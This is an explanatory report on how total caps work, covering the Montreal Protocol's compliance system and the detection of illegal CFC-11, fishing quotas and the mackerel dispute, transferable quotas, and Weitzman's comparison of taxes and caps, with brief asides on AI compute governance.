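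An unusual clause in the Montreal Protocol lets the parties speed up the cuts for a listed chemical by a vote, and the decision binds every party six months after notification. Under most treaties, a stricter limit binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, they need two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Expert panels assess the science and the available technology at least every four years before such decisions.

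Adding a new kind of chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs. It uses the same accounting but weights each gas by its warming effect instead of its ODP, so a tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of CO2. It reduces HFCs to 15–20% of the baseline but doesn't eliminate them. India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and several other hot countries have a later schedule starting in 2028. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*.

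The early HFC limits are loose. According to the Ozone Secretariat, developing countries consumed 20% less than their combined baselines in 2024, although most were allowed to consume 100% of their baseline. This is partly because the baseline formula adds 65% of the old HCFC baseline to actual HFC use. The EU's carbon market also began with more allowances than firms needed, but the HFC treaty already includes the later cuts.

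### Why countries joined and stayed

The economics were favourable from the start. A few dozen companies at most made the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of them. These companies could also make and sell the replacements, so a ban on CFCs created a market they could supply. (It is uncertain whether AI developers would have anything comparable to sell.) Businesses that used CFCs also found cheap alternatives. Spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons, and electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them at all.

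Some governments would have gained from cutting CFCs even without a treaty. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty's controls would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancers. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These totals depend heavily on how the agency valued deaths far in the future, but much lower values would still leave the benefits above the cost. By contrast, a country that cuts its own carbon emissions gets a much smaller share of the benefit and often pays more.

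Developing countries had less reason to join, since they had contributed little to the damage and wanted cheap refrigeration. The treaty gave them more time to comply and, from 1990, money. Developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost over carrying on as before. If a refrigerator factory must replace its filling line because of the treaty, the fund can pay for the replacement but not for an unrelated expansion. Developing and developed countries have equal weight on the committee that runs the fund.

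The treaty explicitly ties what developing countries can achieve to this money. A country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the other parties that it cannot comply because the funding is inadequate, and the compliance procedure then pauses until they have considered the case. Recent funding decisions therefore matter for the cap. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* reported that the treaty's expert panel estimated that 2027–2029 would require $1.23–1.69 billion. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. That is a little over half the lower estimate, and less than the record $965 million for 2024–2026 reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

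The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, which limited leakage and encouraged governments to join. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to them. They later extended the import ban to products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members could also no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption. Each new member reduced the market available to the countries still outside. The treaty still allowed trade with non-members that could show they were meeting its limits.

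### A compliance procedure that begins with help

When a country exceeds its limit, the secretariat first asks it to explain why. If the country cannot show that it complied, the case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which usually negotiates a plan with yearly targets. The full meeting of the parties can offer technical or financial help, issue a warning, or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the capped chemicals. While a country follows an approved plan, the secretariat judges it mainly by the plan's limits.

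Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. They restricted its exports and tied international aid to its progress, but did not fine it. Donors then paid to close the factories, which stopped producing CFCs in 2000, almost five years late. A stricter penalty might have deterred other countries, but it might also have driven Russia out of the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol's penalty failed to keep Canada in that agreement.

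The latest figures show few breaches, most of them in small economies. All parties have reported for every year from 1986 to 2023, and all except Armenia have reported for 2024. By 28 August 2026, a month before the deadline, 136 of the 198 parties had reported for 2025. In 2024, the weighted consumption of all ozone-depleting substances was about 10,600 ODP-tonnes, more than 99.5% below the combined baselines.

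Six developing countries had reported excess consumption for 2025, and all six still owed the secretariat an explanation:

| Country | Chemicals | Limit | Reported consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Methyl bromide | 0 ODP-tonnes | 19.2 |
| Congo | HCFCs | 3.30 ODP-tonnes | 3.58 |
| Equatorial Guinea | HCFCs | 2.05 ODP-tonnes | 4.63 |
| Mali | HFCs | 399,935 tonnes CO2-equivalent | 1,571,571 |
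| Mongolia | HFCs | 57,309 tonnes CO2-equivalent | 67,925 |
| Samoa | HFCs | 20,557 tonnes CO2-equivalent | 28,660 |

Japan and the Netherlands also reported amounts above their limits, but those cases fell under existing rules for laboratory use and for chemicals awaiting destruction.

Mali's case shows how much can depend on the baseline. It has asked to raise the HFC data for its baseline years from an average of about 80,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent to about 1.17 million. If the parties agreed, its limit would rise to roughly 1.49 million tonnes, and its excess would fall from nearly 300% to about 5%. Corrections can also lower a baseline. The committee has recommended approving Belize's request to cut its 2021 figure from about 1.14 million tonnes to 112,000.

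Corrections can also remove a breach. Of eight possible breaches for 2024 that remained open from the previous year, five disappeared when the countries revised their figures. Mozambique cut its reported HFC consumption from 1.18 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to 652,110, just below its limit of 655,255. Eritrea's revised figure was four tonnes under its limit. These corrections may be honest, since customs offices can misclassify chemicals, but they come from the governments whose compliance is in question.

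Trade records provide a partial check, because one country's exports should appear among another's imports. Since 2000 the treaty has required most countries to license this trade, a rule that followed widespread smuggling of CFCs. In 2024, countries reported exports of 643,000 tonnes of controlled chemicals and imports of 607,000. The difference of about 6% may not reflect smuggling, since goods can leave in one year and arrive in the next. Exporters named the destination for 99% of their shipments by weight, while importers named the source for only 72%. Trade records also cannot reveal a chemical that a factory makes and sells illegally inside one country.

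### How scientists discovered illegal CFC-11

Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for foam and similar uses by 2010. Scientists discovered a breach of this ban by measuring CFC-11 in the air. The declared totals had not revealed it, because reported production worldwide had been close to zero since 2006.

Researchers can work out how much CFC-11 people emitted over a year if they know how much the atmosphere held at the start and end of it and what share broke down. The atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes, of which about 100,000 broke down each year. If the total falls by 45,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 55,000 tonnes, and if it falls by only 32,000, they must have been 68,000.

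*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) reports that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, measured at remote sites around the world, fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. It estimates that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25 ± 13%.

The slower fall in CFC-11 concentrations could have had causes other than new production. Old foam and refrigerators still released CFC-11, and demolition might have sped this up, but the leaks would have had to increase implausibly fast to explain the change. Shifts in air circulation could also slow the fall without new emissions, and may have accounted for part of it. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which suggested a new source in the north, and polluted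 air reaching Hawaii contained CFC-11 together with other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. Uncertainty about how quickly CFC-11 breaks down affects the emissions estimates for all years in much the same way, so the increase in emissions was more certain than the total.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon identified foam-making as a likely use of CFC-11. In *Blowing It* (2018), it reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its investigators that they used the chemical in their foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The interviews showed that the trade existed but not how large it was.

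*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced much of the source to eastern China. The study used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations often downwind of China. When CFC-11 rose above its background level, it used weather models to trace where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

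That accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The researchers found no significant rise elsewhere in the areas they could observe, but many parts of the world had no station close enough to detect one. The rest of the increase may have come from other parts of China or from another country, and its size is unclear because both estimates are uncertain.

Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and raided illegal workshops, although the amounts they seized were tiny compared with the emissions. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) found that global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, in a single year. The 2019 total of about 52,000 tonnes was close to the 2008–2012 average. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) found that the region's annual emissions had fallen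 by about 10,000 tonnes since 2014–2017, to about 5,000 tonnes.

The timing suggests that enforcement worked, perhaps helped by the publicity, though the measurements cannot show why the workshops stopped. Some of the harm has yet to occur, because much of the illegal CFC-11 remains inside new foam. Montzka and colleagues estimated that the episode added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank, a range so wide that total illegal production remains largely unknown.

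The physical check did not depend on anyone's honesty, so it succeeded where the declarations failed. CFC-11 has no natural source, lasts for decades and spreads through the whole atmosphere, so measurements from a few dozen stations are enough to estimate global emissions. However, the measurements could not identify a factory, and the first publication came about five years after the increase began. A breach of 2,000 tonnes a year would probably have gone unnoticed. AI computation leaves no comparable trace in the air, so a check on it would have to use other evidence.

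The legal trade in feedstock may also have helped to hide the production. Manufacturers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and an extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would require about 14,500 tonnes of it, only about 4% of what countries reported producing in 2024. KT Press reports that atmospheric estimates for HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, also disagree today with what governments declare.

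### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, which found that ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have declined by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

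The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. Antarctic weather changes the hole's size from year to year, so the long decline in chlorine and bromine is better evidence of recovery than one mild season. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

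## How fishing quotas set and divide a total catch

Fish reproduce, so a cap on fishing can allow a catch every year, whereas the caps on CFCs had to fall to zero. Managers call this cap the total allowable catch. It is the amount of fish that boats may take from one stock in a set period, usually a year. A stock is a population that managers treat as a unit, such as mackerel in the northeast Atlantic. Scientists estimate how much fishing the stock can bear, governments set the total and divide it among themselves, and inspectors check what boats bring ashore. Governments can accept the scientists' figure and still overfish if they cannot agree on the shares, as they have with mackerel for more than a decade.

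### From a stock estimate to a catch limit

A fish stock gains weight as young fish join it and older ones grow, and it loses weight as fish die. A very small stock adds little each year because it has few parents. A stock near its natural maximum also adds little, because the fish compete for food. The simplest model of this, called a surplus-production model, is one formula:

G = r × B × (1 − B/K)

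G is the amount the stock would grow in a year without fishing, and B is the stock's present weight, or biomass. K is the biomass at which an unfished stock levels off, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is greatest when B is half of K. This greatest growth is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that people can take every year without shrinking the stock.

Suppose K is 1 million tonnes and r is 0.4. At 500,000 tonnes the stock grows by 0.4 × 500,000 × 0.5 = 100,000 tonnes a year, which is the MSY. That is 20% of the stock, so managers could use 20% as their target fishing rate. A rate protects a depleted stock better than a fixed tonnage does. At 300,000 tonnes the stock grows by 84,000 tonnes a year, so a 20% catch of 60,000 tonnes lets it recover, but a fixed catch of 100,000 tonnes would shrink it further.

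Suppose scientists overestimate the stock by 30% and report 650,000 tonnes when there are only 500,000. The limit becomes 20% of 650,000, or 130,000 tonnes. The stock grows by only 100,000, so after a year it is down to 470,000. If managers recalculate the limit every year with the same 30% error, boats take 26% of the actual stock annually. The stock and the catch then shrink until the catch equals the stock's yearly growth, which happens at a stock of 350,000 tonnes and a catch of 91,000. If managers instead leave the limit at 130,000 tonnes, the stock falls to about 339,000 tonnes after five years and runs out in the eleventh.

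Real stocks are less regular than this. The number of young fish can vary several-fold from year to year, so no single tonnage is always safe. Larkin (1977), in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*, also objected that the concept leaves out how species affect one another. The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 treats the fishing rate that produces the MSY as an upper limit rather than a target.

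### Advice with an error range

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises governments around the North Atlantic on catches. It estimates the mackerel stock from catch records, an egg survey every three years, a yearly trawl survey and recaptures of electronically tagged fish. In its advice for 2026, *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), ICES estimated that 2.74 million tonnes of mackerel were old enough to spawn.

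ICES compares that estimate with two reference levels. The critical level, 3.07 million tonnes, is the smallest spawning stock that has produced plenty of young fish in the past. The precautionary level, 4.12 million tonnes, adds a margin for error. If the estimate is at the precautionary level, there is about a 5% chance that the stock is actually below the critical level.

The target fishing rate for mackerel is 0.191, which removes about 17% of the main adult age groups in a year. When the stock is below the precautionary level, ICES lowers the rate in proportion, here to 0.191 × 2.74/4.12 = 0.127. That would have allowed a catch of 299,010 tonnes in 2026. But the stock was also below the critical level, so ICES cut the advised catch further, until it forecast an even chance of recovery above that level by 2027. It advised 174,357 tonnes, 70% less than for 2025.

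| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Basis | Chance that the stock is still below the critical level in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fishing | 39% |
| 174,357 | ICES advice | 50% |
| 299,010 | Target rate, lowered in proportion to the stock | 57% |
| 435,390 | Full target rate | 65% |
| 755,143 | Same catch as in 2025 | 79% |

The exact tonnage depends on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. Fish aged two and three make up more than 40% of the forecast stock for 2027, and ICES had to assume their numbers based on past years. The Pelagic Advisory Council advises the EU on fisheries such as mackerel and herring, and its *PelAC MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026) objected to the choice of years. ICES's expert group had used the years from 2014 onwards, but the group that drafted the advice used only those from 2017, a period when fewer young fish survived. According to the advice, it chose the later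 years because they reflected the stock's current low productivity.

A year later the advised catch more than doubled, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, attributed the change to a spawning stock that was back above the limit. Advice can jump like this when a stock is near the limit, because the extra cut applies only below it.

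### How governments divide the total

In the European Union, ministers set most totals, and each country receives a fixed percentage based largely on its catches in the 1970s. EU boats may catch 430 tonnes of eastern Baltic cod by accident in 2026, and Poland's share is 113 tonnes, according to 24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r*. Because the percentages are fixed, ministers argue each year over the total but not over the shares. For 2027 the European Commission proposed cutting the limits on accidental catches by 51% for eastern cod, 88% for western cod and 45% for western herring, but ministers kept all three limits unchanged.

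ICES only advises, and ministers also weigh jobs and income, as The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* explains. Ministers often follow the scientific advice, though. The European Commission's *EU Fisheries Ministers Agree on Fishing Opportunities for 2026* reports that 81% of the fishing opportunities the EU manages in the northeast Atlantic are at maximum sustainable yield (MSY) levels.

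The parties that fish mackerel have not agreed on what percentage of the catch each should get. Mackerel live in the waters of the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russia also catches them, mostly in international waters. Governments have often accepted the total catch that ICES advised, but the quotas they then each set for themselves added up to more. ICES calculates that catches have exceeded its advice by an average of 39% since 2010.

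| Year | ICES advice (thousand tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Actual catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
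| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) | 31% |
| 2026 | 174 | about 390 | not yet known | |

Over the ten years to 2025, boats caught about 2.4 million tonnes more than ICES advised. In most of those years they caught less than their governments' quotas allowed, so the excess came mainly from governments setting quotas above the advice.

The dispute is largely about what to base each country's share on. Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008, as the fish spread north-west into its waters. It would get almost nothing if shares were based on catches before 2005. Basing them on where the fish now swim would take quota from fleets that have caught mackerel for generations. Meanwhile, each side has a reason to keep its catches high, because they may count in a later settlement.

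In December 2025, four of the parties made a partial deal. Under their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the Faroe Islands take 12.00% of the total, Iceland 10.50%, Norway 26.40% and the United Kingdom 30.55%. They set the 2026 total at 299,010 tonnes instead of starting, as before, from ICES's advice of 174,357. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reported that the Faroese government defended the figure as consistent with ICES's MSY principle. The figure matches the proportional rule in ICES's calculations but omits the extra cut for a stock below the critical level. The four parties also asked ICES to test the effects of catches consistently 10%, 20% or 30% above its advice.

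Their shares add up to 79.45%, which does not leave room for the EU's claim, according to Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*. The EU had first followed ICES, setting a provisional limit based on 90% of the advised total. Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* (2026) reported that EU ministers switched to the higher total in March 2026. The European Commission (2026) explained in a letter that the ministers wanted to avoid putting EU fishers at a disadvantage. The EU acted like the firm in the lake example that stops discharging, sees that the others have not, and starts again.

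According to the Commission's letter, the coastal parties' quotas for 2026 add up to about 108% of the 299,010 tonnes. Russia set itself a further 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The combined total is about 390,000 tonnes, or 2.2 times what ICES advised.

Only Russia has faced a penalty. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, limited Russia's mackerel catch there to 1,495 tonnes from August 2026. Other members may not refuel vessels carrying Russian mackerel caught above that limit or transfer fish to or from them at sea, and the EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland can refuse these vessels entry to port. These measures resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, but they target one country while other countries'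 combined catch exceeds the total.

In October 2026 all six coastal parties accepted ICES's figure for the total 2027 mackerel catch but again failed to agree on shares, the Russian trade outlet Fishnews reported in *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. If they repeated their 2026 percentages, their quotas would exceed the new total by about 28,000 tonnes, not counting Russia's catch. The regional commission then adopted the same total and a limit of 1,765 tonnes for Russia, which voted against it, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

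Buyers have also applied pressure, with little success so far. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable seafood, puts the excess catch of mackerel, herring and blue whiting over the past decade at about 7.5 million tonnes, according to Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*. All the region's fisheries for these three species have lost their certification.

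### Transferable quotas for boats

A government can let its boats fish until their combined catch reaches the national quota, then close the season. This gives each owner a reason to catch as much as possible before the others use up the quota. In Alaska, this race had shortened the halibut season to a few days a year by the early 1990s. Boats went out in dangerous weather, and processors had to freeze most of the year's fish at once.

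An individual transferable quota (ITQ) removes the reason to race by giving each owner a percentage of the total catch. An owner with 0.5% of a 100,000-tonne total may catch 500 tonnes at any time in the season, or lease or sell the right to someone who can catch the fish more cheaply. If the stock recovers and the total rises to 120,000 tonnes, the same share allows 600 tonnes, so owners gain from protecting the stock. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared 39 American fisheries with similar ones elsewhere and found that individual shares lengthened seasons.

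*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) is the best-known evidence that ITQs also protect fish. It covers 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had ITQs by the end. It counts a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of its highest recorded catch. By this measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the proportion among ITQ fisheries was about half that among the others.

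Governments might have introduced ITQs mainly where fish were already doing well, so Costello and colleagues compared ITQ fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or for related species, and compared each fishery with its own past. They still found a benefit. Among fisheries without ITQs, the proportion that had collapsed rose by about half a percentage point a year, and each year under an ITQ roughly cancelled that rise. They estimated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

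These results have two weaknesses. A low catch can mean that managers closed a fishery to let it recover, rather than that the fish are gone. Costello and colleagues acknowledged that stock size would be a better measure, but no global database of stock sizes existed. The comparison also mixes the effect of individual shares with the effect of having a total at all, because ITQs divide a scientifically set total, whereas many of the other 11,000 fisheries had no enforced limit.

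Later research separated the effect of capping the total catch from the effect of dividing it into shares. Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, examined 345 stocks. Overfishing affected 9% of stocks with individual shares, 13% of those with only a fleet-wide quota and 41% of those with limits on fishing effort, such as days at sea. Most of the advantage therefore came with the cap, and dividing it into shares added a little. Individual shares also kept catches closer to the quota from year to year, but they had no detectable effect on the amount of fish in the sea. Differences between regions mattered more than any of these rules, so part of the gap between 13% and 41% may reflect where governments use each method. Chu (2009), in *Thirty years later*, found that 12 of 20 stocks grew after their fisheries adopted individual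 transferable quotas (ITQs), while the other eight kept declining.

### When a few owners hold the quota

Most governments gave away the first ITQs in proportion to past catches. The shares became valuable property, and larger companies bought out smaller ones. Unearthed, the journalism unit of Greenpeace, reported in 2018 that five of Britain's richest families owned or controlled 29% of the country's fishing quota. Some owners stop fishing and live on the rent from their quota. *The elephant in the room* (Pinkerton and Edwards, 2009) found that in British Columbia's halibut fishery these rents took most of the value of the catch, leaving little for the crews.

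Two fishermen in Iceland deliberately fished without a quota, were convicted, and complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. The committee decided in 2007 that Iceland had discriminated against them, because the original quota owners could keep or sell a public resource that newcomers had to buy. The decision did not require Iceland to abolish ITQs, and Iceland kept them.

Economists who favour ITQs reply that some concentration is the purpose. If 100 boats chase fish that 40 could catch, 60 of them waste fuel and labour, and being able to sell their quota gives their owners a reason to leave. Governments can also limit concentration while keeping the cap. Iceland restricts any one company to 12% of the combined value of its quotas and charges owners a yearly fee. Alaska limits holdings of halibut quota and requires many owners to be on board when their boats fish. Governments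 that adopt such rules give up some of the savings to protect small ports and newcomers.

Who holds the quota does not affect the fish stock, as long as the total catch stays within the limit. Politically, the limit is harder to separate from how it is divided, because people who believe the shares are unjust have little reason to defend the system.

### Limits on boats, days and engine power

A quota is an output control, because it limits the fish that boats catch. Governments can instead use input controls, which limit the number of boats, their days at sea or the power of their engines. Inspectors can check the first two by counting boats in a harbour and using satellite trackers to record when they leave. Input controls also suit places where one net brings up many species, since a separate quota for each would be hard to follow. EU ministers limit trawlers this way in the western Mediterranean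 and kept the permitted fishing effort for 2026 at its 2025 level, according to EUbusiness.

But a day at sea does not always catch the same amount of fish. If the government limits days, owners buy faster boats and fish around the clock. If it limits engine power, they buy better nets and sonar. This is effort creep, the gradual rise in what a vessel can catch per unit of permitted effort. (Better algorithms may have a similar effect on a limit on AI chips.)

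Palomares and Pauly (2019), in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power*, drew on more than 50 published estimates and estimated that fishing power rises by about 2% a year on average. At that rate, 100 boats limited to 200 days a year each will fish like 122 of the original boats after ten years and like 200 after 35. To offset this, the government would have to cut each boat's days to 164 after ten years and to 100 after 35. The average includes sudden jumps, such as when a fleet first adopts satellite navigation.

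Effort creep can also mislead scientists. If boats catch as much per day as before, the stock may look healthy even though better equipment is making up for fewer fish. Canadian scientists overestimated the cod stock off Newfoundland during the 1980s partly because they relied on catch rates from commercial trawlers. The stock collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992.

### Discards and false reports

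Quotas avoid effort creep, because a better boat reaches the same limit sooner. But they can encourage crews to discard fish, because inspectors usually count what boats land rather than what they kill. A crew with 10 tonnes of quota left may throw back small fish to save its quota for larger ones that sell for more. A crew that has used up its cod quota may keep fishing for haddock and dump the cod that come up in the same net. Most discarded fish die. Pérez Roda and colleagues (2019), in *A third assessment of global marine fisheries discards*, estimated that boats throw away about 9 million tonnes a year, or roughly a tenth of the world's marine catch.

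The EU phased in a ban on discarding most quota species between 2015 and 2019. The ban is hard to enforce at sea without cameras or observers, and it can force a boat to stop fishing for every species once it runs out of quota for one. ICES recorded 37,156 tonnes of mackerel discarded or released from the net in 2008, about 6% of the catch, and 2,966 tonnes, or 0.3%, in 2024. However, only part of the fleet supplies these data, and ICES cannot calculate what share.

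Some boats also land fish without declaring them. In 2005, 66,022 tonnes of ICES's estimated mackerel catch, or 12% of the total, did not appear in official figures. Scottish courts later convicted skippers and processing companies over undeclared mackerel and herring worth about £63 million, which some factories had weighed on hidden scales. ICES suspects so much underreporting before 2000 that its stock model gives catches from those years very little weight. False reports therefore allow catches to exceed the quota and leave scientists with the wrong figures for calculating the next one.

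## When a single total makes sense as a limit

A cap on a total limits harm only if four conditions hold. The harm must depend on the sum of the contributions, and it must rise as that sum rises. A unit from one source must do about as much damage as a unit from another, or regulators must know how to weight the difference. Somebody must also be able to count the units. Carbon dioxide from burning fuel meets all four conditions fairly well, but many other harms fail at least one.

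### Harms that a total does not control

The harm from foot-and-mouth disease isn't proportional to the number of infected animals a country imports. A country would gain little by limiting imports of infected cattle to five a year, because one infected animal can start an epidemic and the other four add almost nothing to the damage. Governments therefore try to keep out every infected animal.

Units can also do different amounts of damage in different places. Suppose a region caps a toxic air pollutant at 100 tonnes a year, and two factories, one in a crowded valley and one on a windy coast, emit 50 tonnes each. A tonne does €3 million of damage in the valley and €1 million on the coast, so the total damage is €200 million. If the valley factory buys 40 tonnes of allowances from the coastal one, the region still emits 100 tonnes and meets its cap. But the valley becomes a "hot spot", and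 the total damage rises to 90 × 3 + 10 × 1 = €280 million.

The regulator could require three allowances for each tonne emitted in the valley. The 40 allowances would cover only about 13 extra tonnes there, and the damage would stay at €200 million. But Williams, in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities*, finds that fixed quotas can work better than tradable ones when units are imperfect substitutes, even if the trading ratio matches the expected damage. One reason is that the right ratio may change as firms trade. If each extra tonne in the valley does more harm than the one before, three allowances per tonne become too few once the valley factory has bought many allowances.

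Hot spots have become a political problem even for carbon markets. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it enters the air, but the plants that emit it often emit other pollutants that harm people nearby. *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?* (Kim, 2023) describes a 2020 letter in which more than 70 environmental justice groups opposed making Mary Nichols head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. She had defended California's carbon market, and much of the letter was about hot spots.

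A regulator can prevent hot spots by forbidding trades, but then firms with cheap ways to cut pollution can't make cuts on behalf of firms with expensive ones. The benefit lost by forbidding trades varies between markets. *Do Environmental Markets Improve Allocative Efficiency?* estimates that California's RECLAIM market for air pollution improved the allocation of cuts between plants by 3.3 percentage points a year, but detects no improvement from a larger American market for nitrogen oxides.

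Harm doesn't always rise with the total, as smog shows. Ground-level ozone, one of smog's main ingredients, forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides from engines and on vapours from fuel, paint and plants. But fresh exhaust also destroys ozone, so a moderate cut in nitrogen oxides can raise ozone levels in a city centre full of traffic. This happened in many cities when traffic collapsed during the lockdowns of 2020. A cap that required only a moderate cut could therefore make ozone worse, though any cut reduces the direct damage that nitrogen oxides do to people's lungs, and a much deeper cut does lower ozone.

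Other harms are impossible to count at the source. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Nobody can record how much pollution seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily check whether a mine has installed the right equipment. A rule about equipment therefore works better than a cap. Sometimes regulators can count something else instead. Under the Montreal Protocol, they count production rather than leaks.

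### Fixing the quantity or fixing the price

Even if a harm meets all four conditions, a government could tax each unit instead of capping the total. If it knew exactly what cuts would cost, the choice would make no difference, because it could set a tax that led to the same total as any cap. In his paper, Weitzman works out which is better when the government has to decide before it knows the costs.

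Under a cap, the total stays fixed and the cost of meeting it varies. Under a tax, firms cut pollution until the next unit would cost more than the tax, so the cost of that last unit stays fixed and the total varies. Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of the tax is:

Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

Δ is an amount of money, and a negative value means the cap is better. C″ is the amount by which the marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more unit, rises with each unit cut. B″ is the corresponding slope for the benefit of cutting one more unit, and it is zero or negative because cleaning up the last bit of pollution is usually worth less than cleaning up the first. σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, meaning the average squared error.

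In the lake example, firms discharge 100 units and need to cut 40. Suppose the 40th unit costs €40 to cut and each further unit costs €1 more than the last, so C″ = 1. The government's estimate is equally likely to be €10 too high or €10 too low, so σ² = 100. A cap makes firms cut 40 units in either case. Under a tax of €40 a unit, they cut 30 if each unit costs €10 more than estimated, and 50 if each costs €10 less.

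Suppose the 40th unit of cuts is also worth €40 to people around the lake, and the value falls by €3 with each further unit (B″ = −3). If costs are high, firms under the tax save €450 by not making the last ten units of cuts, but people lose cleaner water worth €550. If costs are low, firms spend €350 on ten extra units that are worth only €250. The tax is €100 worse than the cap either way, which matches the formula: 100 × (−3)/2 + 100/2 = −100.

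Now suppose the value falls by only €0.20 with each unit. The ten units that firms leave uncut when costs are high are worth €410, and the ten extra units they cut when costs are low are worth €390. The tax is then €40 better than the cap.

The result depends only on which slope is steeper. A cap is better if the benefit of further cuts changes faster than their cost, as it does near a danger point. One of Weitzman's examples is a river about to become unfit for swimming. A tax is better if each unit does about the same damage however many others there are. Weitzman also points out that the worst mistakes happen with taxes. If marginal cost is almost flat, a slightly wrong tax can lead to far too much pollution or far too little, so he expects that cautious planners will often prefer caps.

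Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula because it affects a tax and a cap equally. It does matter if costs and benefits tend to be high together. Firms facing a tax would then cut least when the benefits of cutting were highest, which favours the cap.

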